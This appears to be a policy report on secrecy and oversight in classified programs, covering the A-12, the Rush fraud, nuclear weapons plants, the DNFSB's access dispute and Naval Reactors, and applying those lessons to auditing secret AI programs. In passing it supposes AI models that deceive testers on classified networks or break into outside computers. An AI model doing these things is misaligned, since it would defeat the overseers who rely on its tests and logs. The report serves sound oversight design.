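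By the mid-1990s the National Reconnaissance Office had a large surplus because Congress had funded its satellites years before the bills came due. The unspent money piled up in separate program accounts. The first public estimates, in 1995, were above $1 billion, and by the following year the figure was about $4 billion. Nobody had stolen the money, but the office's own leaders had not known the full amount, and the congressional committees had kept approving new funds because they did not know about the surplus. In February 1996 the director of central intelligence and the defense secretary removed the office's two top officials.

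### David Rush's invented program

A secret program can also be entirely made up. On October 6, 2026, David Rush, a former senior CIA official, pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. The Department of Justice's *Former Federal Employee Pleads Guilty to Defrauding the Federal Government* (2026) puts the loss at about $194 million.

Court documents summarized in *Former CIA official with Top Secret clearance admits to $194 million fraud* (Gioino, 2026) show that the official, Rush, had a job that let him both decide what a project needed and approve the resources for it. Around October 2025, he invented a special access program that supposedly had to buy luxury property in Florida. He held fake briefings to admit contractors to the program and had one of them sign a nondisclosure agreement. When an agency contracting official questioned the spending, Rush replied that the official had no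 "need to know". A contractor sent about $145 million to a company set up at Rush's direction, which billed for "consulting".

For a second fictitious activity, Rush got a subcontractor to buy 298 gold bars, which cost the government about $46 million. FBI agents found all of them at his home on May 19, 2026. His lawyer told a court in June that he had obtained the gold properly and had never claimed to own it, according to the Associated Press' *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026). Rush has since pleaded guilty and faces up to 20 years in prison at his sentencing on January 28, 2027.

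Some of the story remains unproved. Anonymous sources said Rush had described the program as preparation for keeping the government running after a catastrophe and had formally admitted two colleagues to it. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official accused of stealing $40 million in gold* (2026) explained that this would have stopped them from discussing it with anyone else. The colleagues may not have known the program was fake. The Justice Department is still investigating, and the director of national intelligence has asked the intelligence community's inspector general to look into the case.

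An ordinary expense review led the CIA to an officer who had allegedly created a fake intelligence operation. The review could not locate the gold and cash he had requested, according to UPI's *CIA officer who had gold bars allegedly created a fake intelligence operation* (2026). The check worked because someone could open a safe and count its contents. An official who billed an agency for an imaginary AI training run would be harder to catch this way, because rented computing time leaves no physical goods to count. An auditor would have to compare the bill with the data center's job records and electricity use, and ask to see the model.

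The overseers of secret budgets can be corrupt too. Aftergood (2006), in *Classified Budgets and Congressional Corruption*, pointed to Randy Cunningham, a California congressman who sat on the House Intelligence Committee and went to prison for taking bribes from defense contractors.

### Whether secrecy caused the waste

There is good evidence that secrecy delayed the discovery of the A-12's overrun, though these cases don't establish that secrecy wastes money in general. Once the cost office had access, it found a $1 billion problem in about two days. With ordinary access, it would probably have raised the alarm in the autumn of 1989, before Cheney's review began, and Betti would have had less reason to treat Christle as a newcomer.

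But secrecy didn't make the aircraft too heavy, and it doesn't explain why cleared people ignored what they saw. The Navy's own analyst, the program manager and the auditors in the factories all had access. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy as only one of several causes, along with overly optimistic contractors and officials who were reluctant to press the problem on their superiors.

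The type of contract may also have contributed to the A-12's problems. The Pentagon adopted fixed-price contracts in the early 1980s to control costs, and the policy badly damaged many weapons programs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). One of them was the P-7, a Navy patrol plane that Lockheed was developing openly. The Navy canceled it in July 1990, a few months before the A-12 was canceled, also because of overruns and delays. Lockheed disclosed an overrun of about $300 million in November 1989, roughly a year after winning the competition, whereas the A-12's contractors took almost two and a half years to report theirs. This difference fits the idea that secrecy delays bad news, but a comparison of two programs cannot prove it.

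Open programs often run over budget. A 2006 RAND study found that completed weapons programs had cost an average of 46 percent more than planned at the start of full development. The 2003 panel that criticized Future Imagery Architecture also reviewed SBIRS High, a missile-warning satellite program whose budget and troubles were public. The panel found much the same faults in both, including unrealistic cost estimates and weak management. SBIRS High ended up costing several times its original estimate.

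Some secret programs have also done very well. Lockheed flew the U-2 spy plane in August 1955, about eight months after the CIA approved the project, and delivered the first 20 for less than the contract price. The F-117 stealth attack plane entered service in 1983, five years before the Air Force acknowledged it. Lockheed had first tested the idea on two small prototypes, which both crashed but showed that the design could hide from radar. The A-12, by contrast, went into full development without a flying prototype.

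Corona, the first American photographic spy satellite program, began in 1958 and failed about a dozen times before it returned a capsule of usable film in August 1960. That film covered more Soviet territory than all the previous U-2 flights combined. A public program might not have survived so many failures. Supporters of secret AI research could fairly say that secrecy gives engineers time to fail, but only if the failures are harmless to outsiders, as Corona's were.

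The U-2 and Corona programs had small teams, and their government managers worked closely with the engineers and could see all of the work. Those managers had less need for an outside cost office to find problems. A frontier AI project would have some of the same advantages if it stayed small. But it would spend billions of dollars on data centers and chips, and the larger programs in this group, such as the A-12 and Future Imagery Architecture, had worse records.

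No public study appears to have systematically compared overruns in secret and open programs. Such a study would be difficult because the government decides which secret programs the public hears about. It tends to declassify major successes, while serious failures tend to come out in court or in hearings, so ordinary programs are probably missing from the public record. RAND's figures come from reports to Congress that leave out the most sensitive classified programs. The evidence supports the conclusion that secrecy removes people who might notice a failing program, and that losses can grow for longer when those who remain are unwilling to listen. It does not support the broader claim that secrecy wastes money.

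By law, major weapons programs must have an independent cost estimate, and the Defense Department must notify Congress if the cost per unit rises past set limits. If it rises far enough, the defense secretary must cancel the program or certify that it is essential. But the secretary can exempt a program from both rules by determining that it is "highly sensitive" and classified. Since 2003, a separate law has required independent estimates for intelligence systems that cost more than $500 million, so a secret military AI program might escape a check that would apply to the same work at the CIA. The notification rule would fit AI poorly anyway, since a model that an agency can copy for almost nothing has no meaningful cost per unit.

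### Warning signs in an AI program

An auditor with access to a secret program can look for the signs that people missed or ignored in these cases.

| Warning sign | Earlier example | What it could look like in an AI program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No independent cost estimate | Secrecy rules kept the cost office away from the A-12 until March 1990 | Only the project's own team has estimated the money, computing power and time that the next model needs |
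| Milestones redefined | Estimates for the A-12 assumed that the Navy would accept a plane heavier than the contract allowed | The team lowers a safety threshold or replaces a test after a model fails it |
| Doubters refused access | Rush told a contracting official that he had no need to know | An evaluator who questions a result can see only a summary, not the transcripts |
| Routine reports missing | Navy headquarters never received the A-12's standard performance report | Test results stop arriving because the reporting software lacks approval for the secret network |
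| Payments ahead of progress | The A-12's contractors collected $227 million too much | Spending on chips and electricity rises, but the team cannot show the models or logs that it should have produced |

An independent estimate for an AI program should cover performance as well as cost. Developers can use the size of a training run to estimate fairly well how accurately a model will predict text. An outside estimator with a security clearance could forecast this before the run starts and ask for an explanation if the result falls far short. Forecasting works much less well for dangerous abilities or deceptive behavior, which have surprised developers before, so the auditor has to rely on tests for those.

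Auditors can judge changed milestones more easily if the program records each test and its pass mark before training begins. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a test, such as finding that the answers were in the model's training data. Auditors should be more suspicious if the change came after a failure and nobody outside the team approved it.

Access refusals should be recorded too, including who asked, who refused, and why. Christle's experience also suggests admitting independent analysts at the start. If an evaluator first sees a secret model three weeks before its deployment and finds a serious fault, the project's managers may respond that newcomers do not understand the model.

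Checks on spending and schedules catch only some failures. The U-2 was early and cheap because it worked, but an AI program could finish on time and under budget by cutting its safety tests short. An auditor who sees a project running well ahead of schedule should therefore ask which tests the team skipped or shortened.

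## An outside safety regulator and the record of the nuclear weapons complex

For more than forty years, the agencies that made American nuclear weapons set their own safety rules and judged their own compliance. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's plants on January 1, 1947. It ordered the bombs, hired companies such as DuPont and General Electric to run the plants, and set limits on the radiation that workers and neighbors could receive. It also controlled what anyone could say about the work, since most facts about making weapons were Restricted Data.

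Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, mainly because the agency both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation of the power plants but not the weapons plants. The weapons plants passed to another agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy (DOE), which went on regulating itself. DOE also argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from hazardous waste law, so environmental inspectors from other agencies mostly stayed out. The companies running the plants faced little financial risk from accidents because the government had promised to pay nearly all their damages and legal bills.

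Self-regulation had some successes. In 1947 a panel of AEC advisers reviewed the plants and concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949 the plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington state, had cut its daily emissions of radioactive iodine to a thousandth of their wartime peak. The plant's own health staff had identified the hazard and knew how to reduce it, and the AEC's managers supported them.

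### What the plants released, and when the public found out

Most of the damage became public decades after it occurred.

| Place | What happened | When | When the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanford, Washington | Plants released about 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine | 1944–47 | 1986 and after |
| Hanford, Washington | The Green Run, a deliberate release of about 8,000 curies of the same iodine | December 1949 | 1986 |
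| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | A plant lost or could not account for about 2.4 million pounds of mercury | 1950–63 | 1983 |
| Fernald, Ohio | A uranium plant released about 310 metric tons of uranium into the air | 1951–88 | 1984 and after |
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Two major plutonium fires | 1957 and 1969 | 1970, for plutonium beyond the fence |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | About 30 significant reactor incidents | 1957–85 | 1988 |
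| Several hospitals | Doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium | 1945–47 | 1970s in outline; patients' names in 1993 |

Hanford released iodine-131 while extracting plutonium. Workers irradiated uranium fuel in a reactor and then dissolved it in acid, which freed the iodine as a gas. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so nearly all of it decays if the fuel is left to cool for a few months. During the war, operators dissolved the fuel early because the army needed plutonium. The iodine settled on pastures, got into cows' milk, and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it, especially children. For comparison, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant released about 15 curies of iodine-131.

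The Green Run was an intelligence experiment. After the first Soviet atomic test, the Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off, and Hanford's emissions had become too clean to practice on. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in January 1994, found that on December 3, 1949, Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, with its pollution scrubbers turned off. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) puts the total release of iodine and other radioactive gases at almost 28,000 curies.

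The weather was wrong for the Green Run, and the plume hung over the area for several days. Some nearby vegetation had up to 400 times the contamination that officials then considered safe for livestock in the long term. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, judged the risk negligible but reported that his health staff would resist repeating the test. ACHRE thought the effects on public health were quite limited, though partly by luck, since nobody planning the test knew about the danger from contaminated milk. The committee couldn't find much benefit from the test either, and the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work don't mention it.

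At Oak Ridge, workers used mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. DOE at first estimated that about 240,000 pounds of the mercury had run into a creek that flows through the city. Fernald, near Cincinnati, was called the Feed Materials Production Center, and some of its neighbors thought it made animal feed. The 1957 fire at Rocky Flats, near Denver, burned through the filters meant to keep plutonium inside the building. In 1970 a rod melted at a Savannah River reactor, and about 900 people spent three months cleaning up.

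### Secrecy to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits

Some of this secrecy protected real military information, but officials also recorded other motives. The National Academies have noted that Army rules of 1936 let officials classify information that might injure the "prestige" of any government activity. The AEC inherited this attitude. On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to H. A. Fidler, an AEC official at Oak Ridge, asking that no document be released if it referred to medical experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

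The memo was one of several such cases. In April 1949, according to the notes to ACHRE's final report, the AEC's public relations and insurance staff were still reading medical papers before their release. In February 1948 the insurance staff warned that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees", although they did not expect it to do the commission unjustified harm. Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, had proposed in September 1947 to classify every document with information about known public health hazards.

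Doctors injected the 18 patients with plutonium to find out how fast the body gets rid of it, and the results helped the AEC protect its workers. The report on the injections was not available to the public until 1971, according to DOE's online history of the experiments. In a 1950 memo, Joseph Hamilton, a researcher who had taken part in the injections, suggested using chimpanzees in a new series of radiation tests and compared tests on people to Nazi experiments. *1950 memo said n experiments were nazi like* (Deseret News, 1993) printed extracts from the memo.

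In October 1995, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) reported that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, most of them with small doses that were unlikely to cause harm. ACHRE found that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had publicly declared that only national security justified secrecy, but had kept wartime experiments secret because of public opinion and possible lawsuits, even where officials had not invoked national security. Officials sometimes lied, including by denying that the AEC experimented on people. They also kept too few records for those affected to learn later what had happened to them.

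Some of the committee's findings were less damning. After about 1950, officials very rarely classified the existence of an experiment on people, and researchers had published some of the experiments in medical journals. In 1951 President Truman limited classification to matters of national security. But officials then withheld embarrassing information informally. At meetings on military medical research, they told participants that the material was unclassified but should not reach the press.

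At Hanford, secrecy also interfered with protecting people. During the war, DuPont proposed a practice evacuation, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, refused because it would destroy the project's security. In 1946, Hanford officials sent a biologist, Karl Herde, to find out how much radioactive iodine had reached local farm animals. Two security agents went with him and introduced him to farmers as an animal specialist from the Department of Agriculture. Herde held a radiation detector against the animals' throats while the agents distracted their owners. The farmers cooperated fully without learning about the iodine.

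In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing. Hanford published no figures on contaminated fish until many years later. It worried about its public image, but it also had a legitimate security concern, since figures on the river's contamination could have helped a foreign government estimate how much plutonium the plant was making.

ACHRE suggested that officials can handle such conflicts by keeping the purpose and technical means of a dangerous activity secret while still telling people that a risk exists. Britain did roughly this in October 1957, when a reactor caught fire at Windscale in northwest England and released perhaps 20,000 curies of iodine-131. The government suppressed the full report on the causes for thirty years, but within days it banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland.

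### How the secrets came out

Many of the discoveries began with a measurement. After the 1969 fire at Rocky Flats, Edward Martell, a chemist at an atmospheric research center in nearby Boulder, tested soil around the plant for contamination from the fire and found plutonium well outside the fence. The AEC confirmed the finding in 1970 but traced most of the plutonium to leaking waste drums rather than the fire.

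In 1982, the ecologist Stephen Gough found high levels of mercury in vegetation along the creek at Oak Ridge. A small local newspaper, the *Appalachian Observer*, then requested the weapons plant's records under the Freedom of Information Act. In May 1983, DOE released an internal report from 1977 that gave the amount of mercury the plant had lost. Environmental groups sued, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled that hazardous waste law applied to the plant. The ruling gave state and federal environmental inspectors a legal basis for entering weapons plants.

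People living near the Fernald plant learned in late 1984 that it had released uranium dust through a faulty filter, and that officials had known since 1981 about uranium in nearby wells. The residents sued the company that ran the plant, and in 1989 DOE agreed to pay $78 million.

In February 1986, after requests from activists, DOE made public 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years. Local residents and reporters, including Karen Dorn Steele of Spokane's *Spokesman-Review*, found references in them to a "Green Run". Seven years later Senator John Glenn had GAO look into similar releases of radioactive material, and it reported thirteen. Once ACHRE began its work, the agencies found far more such releases in their own files.

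The Chernobyl disaster happened in April 1986, two months after the Hanford release. One of Hanford's reactors, like Chernobyl's, used graphite to slow neutrons and had no containment dome. The accident persuaded DOE, which had long gone without outside review, to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine its reactors. The academy's 1987 report criticized the department for relying too heavily on its contractors and urged it to accept outside oversight. DOE shut down the Hanford reactor in January 1987 and never restarted it.

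Congress made the Savannah River incidents public in the autumn of 1988 by releasing a DuPont memo that listed them. DuPont said it had reported the incidents to the government's local office. Officials in Washington had apparently not heard about many of them, so secrecy and poor communication had kept the lessons from the government's own safety staff as well as the public.

On June 6, 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a federal plant owned by the Department of Energy (DOE), to investigate illegal handling of waste. Rockwell, which ran the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Rocky Flats never resumed full production. Some of the grand jurors wanted to indict DOE officials too, but prosecutors refused, and the court sealed much of the evidence.

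The human experiments had been partly public for years. A congressional staff report, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), described 31 experiments on about 695 people and received little attention. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* published the names and life stories of several of the plutonium patients. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, was then starting a program to release old secrets, and Clinton appointed ACHRE within two months. In 1996 the government paid $4.8 million to settle claims over 12 patients, nearly all of whom had died.

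### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an outside safety body, in September 1988. The president fills its five seats with civilian experts in nuclear safety, subject to Senate approval. No more than three members may belong to the same party. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board is the only federal agency that provides independent safety oversight at defense nuclear sites.

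By law, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the energy secretary in the secretary's role as "operator and regulator" of the weapons plants, a phrase that *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes from the statute. Congress thus left the Energy Department to regulate itself and added an adviser. The board's cleared staff inspect the plants, some of them full time. The board can also hold hearings and investigate accidents, but it cannot fine anyone or shut anything down.

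The law requires the secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The board sends its formal recommendations to the secretary and publishes them, apart from any classified matter. The secretary may reject a recommendation but must respond publicly. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends the recommendation to the president, who makes the decision. The staff's regular reports on each site are also public, even though the sites handle some of the government's most closely held secrets.

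These powers have led to safety improvements. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the main plutonium building at Los Alamos could expose people nearby to more than a hundred times DOE's guideline dose. DOE accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory strengthened the building and reduced the amount of plutonium that could burn. But ten years later DOE rejected a recommendation on the Savannah River plants that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The board could only ask for annual reports on improvements there, and in 2026 DOE missed the deadline for one.

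### The dispute over the board's access

In May 2018 DOE issued an order that let the department decide what the board needed to see. At a public hearing that August, the board's staff testified that they were already having trouble getting documents, including some about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that DOE officials denied changing their approach to safety. Congress sided with the board in a law for fiscal year 2020, which allowed the secretary to refuse access only to a person who lacked the right clearance or did not need the information for the board's work. The two agencies signed an agreement on the details in 2022.

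The agreement held for about three years. In July 2025 the board told Congress in a one-page letter that DOE had denied it nothing in the previous six months (DNFSB 2025). On March 10, 2026, two senior DOE officials sent a memo instructing the managers of the department's sites not to give the board draft safety standards or internal deliberations. If managers thought a request might exceed the board's authority, they had to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

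DOE bases its case on limits that Congress wrote into the law. The board can advise but has no authority to direct operations, its jurisdiction covers only defense nuclear facilities, and its functions exclude the safety of the weapons themselves. The memo also stressed that the president and the secretary have their own duty to protect health and safety, and a right to deliberate in private.

DNFSB (2026) replied on April 29 by pointing to the rest of the same provisions. The sentence after the weapons exclusion entitles the board to any weapons information it needs for its work. The 2020 amendments forbid the board to publish DOE's internal deliberations, a rule that would make little sense if the board could not see them. GAO had also found that the 2018 order wrongly let DOE decide on access. The board's reading of the law seems to be the better one, but the board has no means of enforcing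 it.

By July the board was telling Congress about eight explicit refusals and calling its access problems "the most significant in its history". DOE had stopped letting the board's staff listen to a regular safety call among the weapons sites, and had refused them the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. The board also had to abandon a review of electrical testers at Pantex, which can be dangerous if they send stray current into a nuclear explosive (DNFSB, 2026). In Nevada, DOE blacked out the parts of safety reports that it considered outside the board's jurisdiction, so the board could not check that judgment. The Nevada dispute was still unresolved on November 23, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

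The board is also running out of members. Its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of a quorum, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers left when his term ended that October. Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, has been the only member since then, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). After a year without a quorum, the board lost the power to issue formal recommendations, which oblige the secretary to respond publicly. The Spokesman-Review had warned that this would happen. The staff still inspect and write reports, but some DOE officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering the board.

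The law that strengthened the board's access in 2020 also made this problem worse by preventing members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms expired. A president who finds the board inconvenient can now disable much of it by not nominating replacements. The vacancies may have other causes, and the board also had earlier problems of its own making. GAO found that bad relations among the members had once reduced its effectiveness.

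Weapons production is rising, and the agency that runs the plants has its largest workload since the Cold War, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). In August 2026 DOE announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its internal directives and canceled four. DOE says the change holds contractors accountable for results instead of procedures. On November 20 lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate the project because they feared it would end standardized reporting of accidents and injuries, according to a letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Environmental law now applies to the plants and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can still complain in public, so *Virtual Briefing* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns on nuclear weapons, goes too far in presenting the project as a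 return to the habits of the Cold War. However, the board's access depends more on DOE's cooperation than the board's statute suggests.

### Compensation, cleanup and the Hanford lawsuit

Congress has created two compensation programs. The first, created in 1990, pays uranium workers and people who lived downwind of nuclear tests. It had paid about $2.7 billion when it lapsed in June 2024, and Congress revived and expanded it in 2025. The second, created in 2000, covers sick workers from the weapons plants and had paid more than $25 billion in compensation and medical bills by the end of 2024. Neither program pays people for having lived near Hanford.

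DOE has spent roughly $200 billion cleaning up the weapons sites since 1989 and expects to spend over $500 billion more. In 2025 it estimated the remaining cost at Hanford alone at $364 billion to $589 billion. The top of that range exceeds some estimates for the whole country because they are based on different assumptions. Much of the work at Hanford involves roughly 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks.

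Hanford's neighbors had to go to court over thyroid disease and cancer, and beginning in 1990 several thousand of them sued DuPont, General Electric and other contractors. The government paid for the companies' defense, which cost more than $60 million. In a 2005 trial of six sample cases, juries awarded two people a total of about $545,000. Many of the plaintiffs had died by the time the last claims were settled in 2015, nearly thirty years after DOE released the documents and seventy years after the largest emissions.

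The plaintiffs' hardest task was to prove that Hanford's iodine had caused a particular illness. A federally funded study examined 3,440 people who had been children near the plant. Its final report, published in 2002, found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses. Critics answered that the dose estimates were too uncertain to rule out an effect. ACHRE had predicted in 1995 that many residents would not believe such a study whatever it found, because the government had deceived them for so long.

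### How much of the harm came from secrecy

Secrecy did not cause the largest releases. Hanford's wartime emissions came mainly from the rush to build a bomb. Scientists did not yet understand the danger from contaminated milk, so even a plant that operated openly would probably not have warned parents about it. Oak Ridge lost its mercury during a similar rush to build hydrogen bombs, at a time when private factories also poured mercury into rivers. Managers in open industries also concealed harm. In Japan, the chemical company Chisso hid evidence in 1959 that its mercury was poisoning people in the town of Minamata, and kept discharging it for years.

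The effects of secrecy are easier to see in cases where experts already understood the danger. The Oak Ridge plant stopped using mercury in 1963, but people living along the creek did not know for twenty years that it was there, and some of the creek's contaminated soil was used as fill around the city. Windscale shows the value of a timely warning. Uranium miners fared worst. From about 1950, government doctors studied radon gas in the mines and knew that it probably caused lung cancer, but they agreed not to alarm the miners in return for access to the mines. By 1990, about 410 of the 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer, compared with about 75 expected at normal rates. Better ventilation would have prevented many of these deaths. Hardly any of this information was classified, but the doctors' silence was enough to keep it from the miners.

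ACHRE judged that, in the cases it had studied, secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage to individuals, communities and the government than the radiation had done physically (quoted in FYI's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995). That is hard to test because lost trust and cancer have no common measure, and the miners are an obvious exception. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that production pressure and ignorance started most of the damage and secrecy prolonged it by keeping away people who would have demanded a remedy.

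### What carries over to AI

An agency that both built secret AI models and approved their safety would have the same conflict of interest as the AEC, and would probably face similar pressure to finish before a rival. It would also be tempted, as the AEC was, to treat embarrassing results as dangerous to disclose. As with Hanford's contamination of the river, a truthful account of an AI accident can reveal a secret, in this case how capable the model is.

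The biggest difference is that radiation and mercury left physical traces. Martell needed no clearance to collect soil in Colorado, and the AEC could not prevent the plutonium in it from being detected. If a model deceives its testers on a classified network, the evidence is in logs and transcripts that the program controls and can delete in seconds. Outsiders might notice some failures, such as a model breaking into an outside computer. They can also observe a data center's size and electricity use, but these would tell them little about whether the model inside was safe. The weapons plants were exposed after an outsider found a trace, a reporter asked for documents and a court ordered access. With a classified AI program, that process might never begin.

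The later reconstruction of Hanford's iodine releases depended on the plant's daily records of reactor power, fuel loading and cooling times, which the National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* called comprehensive and complete. An early estimate of 450,000 curies for 1944 to 1947 rose to 685,000 as the work went on. A secret AI program could make a similar inquiry possible by storing copies of each model's weights and test transcripts where its managers could not erase them.

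Nuclear regulators also have agreed units of measurement. The board could tell DOE that a possible dose was a hundred times the guideline, and both sides knew what that meant. No comparable unit exists for how likely a model is to deceive people, so an AI safety board would have more trouble proving that a program had exceeded a safety limit, and its findings would be easier to dispute.

The DNFSB is still the best available template for an outside regulator of secret AI work, because it has shown that a cleared body can inspect a weapons plant and publish what it finds. Its recent troubles suggest some changes to the design for an AI board. The AI board should decide for itself which models and documents fall within its remit. If it relied on the NSA director's list of covered models, it could lose sight of a model as the DNFSB lost sight of parts of the Nevada site. It should have a right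 to see drafts and unfinished models, since advice on a model's safety is most useful before the model goes into use. Its members should stay in office until their successors arrive.

The board's procedures would also have to be faster. DOE gets 30 days to comment on a draft recommendation, and the secretary has another 45 days to respond after the board publishes the final version. Those 75 days matter little for a building that will stand for decades, but an AI program could replace a model in that time.

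## Safety authority inside a secret program and the Naval Reactors record

The Energy Department regulated its own weapons plants badly, but Naval Reactors, an office it shares with the Navy, has regulated itself for more than 75 years with a much better record. The office, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, is responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. Much of its technology is classified. Neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nor the outside safety board for the weapons plants has authority over it. Supporters of a secret AI project could therefore cite Naval Reactors as evidence that a safety authority inside the program is enough.

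Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, founded Naval Reactors in 1948, before anyone had built a reactor for a ship. Its first submarine, USS Nautilus, put to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover ran the office until 1982, and it still largely uses his methods.

### The published record

By the end of 2024, the office had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year), and its ships had traveled more than 177 million miles on nuclear power, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). It had 97 reactors in service and reported that it had never had a reactor accident. A more recent American Nuclear Society article, *Access anywhere, anytime*, puts the distance above 179 million miles.

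Radiation doses in the program are low and have fallen greatly. In 1967 the office limited each person to 5 rem a year, 27 years before that became the federal limit. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.) According to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. In 2025 shipyard workers averaged 0.009 rem and fleet personnel 0.006. The program's total exposure was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy now has more nuclear ships.

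Radioactive releases are also small. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that ships and their support facilities released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore in 2025, as in every year since 1971. That figure excludes tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. The program releases up to 200 curies of tritium a year, less than a single commercial nuclear power station does, and nearly all of it is released far out at sea.

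The absence of accidents is limited evidence of safety. If serious reactor accidents happened once every 2,500 reactor-years on average, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 7,600. The NRC's goal for civilian plants is less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Naval Reactors would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that it meets this goal. Confidence in the reactors therefore also depends on engineers' ability to calculate how they will behave.

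### GAO's review in 1991

In their dose report, Mueller and colleagues describe two outside reviews of the program's radiation safety, from 1983 and 1991. GAO carried out the 1991 review after allegations about safety at the Knolls laboratory in New York, including overexposure to radiation, unsafe reactor design and careless waste disposal. GAO (1991) sent a memo to more than 4,000 people who worked there, inviting them to come forward on weekends or after work. Its staff took their own air samples, checked dose records and read thousands of classified documents.

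GAO found no basis for the claims that conditions were unsafe. It reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports on the office's training reactors and found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel. The office's local staff had carried out 919 formal audits in three years. At the Idaho site, one month's list of radiation safety faults had 199 entries, nearly all minor. Contractors said they pursued small faults to avoid large ones. GAO had often criticized other parts of the Energy Department, but that April GAO told a congressional committee that it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program in DOE".

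The review also found that groundwater at the Bettis laboratory in Pennsylvania contained an industrial solvent at levels above drinking water standards, and that the Idaho site had 68 places that might be contaminated. Officials had wrongly classified some documents, though GAO saw no sign that they did so to hide problems. It thought secrecy had nevertheless made the public more suspicious.

GAO's review is good evidence about the laboratories as they were 35 years ago. It covered two of them and seven training reactors on land, but not the submarines and carriers, where most of the program's reactors are.

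### How the office works

**A long-serving director.** President Reagan issued Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982, as Rickover left, to preserve the arrangements Rickover had built. Congress made it law in 1984. The director serves for eight years unless the secretaries of energy and the navy agree to change the term. The director also has direct access to both secretaries. Someone in office that long will probably still be there when a bad design decision causes trouble, and has less reason to please superiors to win a quick promotion. Admirals Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald each served the full eight years, but John Richardson left after three, in 2015, to become the Navy's top officer.

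The director controls naval reactors from research and design to disposal, and also controls the training and assignment of the people who run them. A small headquarters staff makes all major technical decisions. Nobody can therefore escape responsibility for a faulty reactor by passing it to another agency. However, the director is responsible for both the reactors' performance and their safety, the same conflict of interest that did so much damage at the Atomic Energy Commission.

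The results may differ partly because of who bears the risk. Sailors sleep near the reactor. An accident could also close foreign harbors to American ships, which now visit more than 150 ports, and other governments can test the water themselves. Hanford's managers exposed people living nearby to a danger those people did not know about and could not refuse. The leaders of a secret AI project would share some of the danger from their models, but most would fall on people outside the project.

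**Personal selection.** Rickover interviewed every officer who applied, often harshly, and seated some in a chair with shortened front legs to see how they coped. His successors still interview candidates. Those who get in spend about a year in classrooms and at a training reactor, then must qualify again on each new ship. The interviews give the director a say in the quality of everyone who will supervise a reactor, but they could also fill the program with people who think like the director.

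Captains of nuclear ships write to the director of Naval Reactors about their reactors' problems. Each shipyard has a government representative who reports to the director rather than to the yard's managers. Radiation safety technicians must stop anyone working in a way that could cause a fault, and serious faults go to headquarters, where the director reviews them. As performance improved, the office began to count ever smaller faults as incidents. This keeps the staff alert, but Mueller and colleagues concede that incident counts can no longer measure performance over time. Outsiders have therefore lost a simple way to tell whether the program is getting worse.

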